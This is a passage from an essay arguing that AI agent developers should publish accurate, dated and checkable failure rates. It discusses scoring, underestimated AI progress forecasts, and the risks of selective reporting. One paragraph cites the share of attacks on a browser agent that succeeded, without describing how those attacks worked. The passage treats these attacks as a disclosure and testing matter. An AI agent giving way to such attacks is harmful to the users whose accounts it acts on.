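A developer that exaggerates how often its agent fails, in order to be safe, is also being inaccurate, and it wastes users' time. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one email out of 1,000, but its developer warns of one in ten. A user who spends a minute checking each email will take almost 17 hours, on average, to find one mistake. Had they known the true rate, they might sensibly have checked only the important emails.

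The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, stating either 60% or 100% worsens the expected score by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 error. The practical harm may differ, because overconfidence about payments does more damage than excessive caution. A developer can allow for this by publishing the lower end of its confidence interval, as long as it explains that the figure is a cautious limit and not its best estimate.

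People outside the AI companies have recently underestimated AI progress, although critics of hype usually warn about overestimating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

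Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April.

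Most of the forecasts concerned capability or revenue, so this record does not show that developers' warnings are too harsh. The 80% horizon comes closest to measuring reliability, but it allows one failure in five. Todd also found that forecasters had been right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

By August 15, 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions and found that only one came true. One of the failures was Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, and one success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. This record is good evidence that some famous predictions failed, but not that forecasts of AI progress have generally been too optimistic.

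Claims about what AI can't do, like claims about what it can do, need a date. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. This was probably true at the time, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he judged that they were close.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, is a good example of how to report such a result. Wilson reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025. Wilson added that the latest difference was not statistically significant and that the sample could not confirm that the professionals were really ahead. Headlines such as "AI still can't beat the professionals" or "AI has caught up" would have been simpler but less accurate.

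### Objections to publishing numbers

Figures about agents go out of date quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a horizon measured a year ago is about a tenth of the current one. Readers can allow for a figure's age if it has a date and a version number, but they can't tell whether an undated warning is outdated. Developers could also give each figure an expiry date and withdraw it when they change the underlying model.

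The cost of retesting is a more serious problem. A developer that updates its agent every month might not want to pay people to judge thousands of runs each time. It could run a smaller test on every update, report those interim figures with a wider interval, and save the full test for major changes. Companies whose agents do millions of tasks could also sample real work, with customers' permission, and have people check it.

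Developers can also inflate a reported success rate by publishing only their best test score. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80%, and its developer runs 20 different tests of 50 tasks each. By luck alone, the best of the 20 scores will probably be around 90%. Publishing only that score would mislead readers even if every fact in the statement were correct. The developer could prevent this by announcing the test before running it or by having an outside organization choose the tasks.

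Even an accurate figure may not apply to a particular user's work. Developers can reduce this problem by reporting separate rates for different kinds of task, and users can run a small trial. If the imaginary invoicing agent succeeds 92% of the time, the chance that it fails on five or more of a user's first 20 invoices is less than 2%. A user who sees that many failures has good reason to think that the published rate doesn't apply to their invoices. A trial of 20 can reveal a large mismatch with little effort, though it can't confirm that an agent is highly reliable.

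The hardest objection to answer is that publishing failure rates penalizes the candid company. When Anthropic disclosed that 11.2% of attacks on Claude for Chrome succeeded, a competitor that had published nothing may have looked safer. In theory, customers should assume the worst about a company that doesn't publish its failure rate, which would push all but the least reliable developers to disclose. This works only if customers notice the omission and know that the company could have tested its product. In laboratory experiments, the economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information.

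Candid developers would be at less of a disadvantage if every developer had to report the same figures in the same format. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. Even without a law, large customers can require a statement with the elements of a checkable claim before they buy an agent. Individual subscribers have much less bargaining power, so they would benefit most from a common rule.
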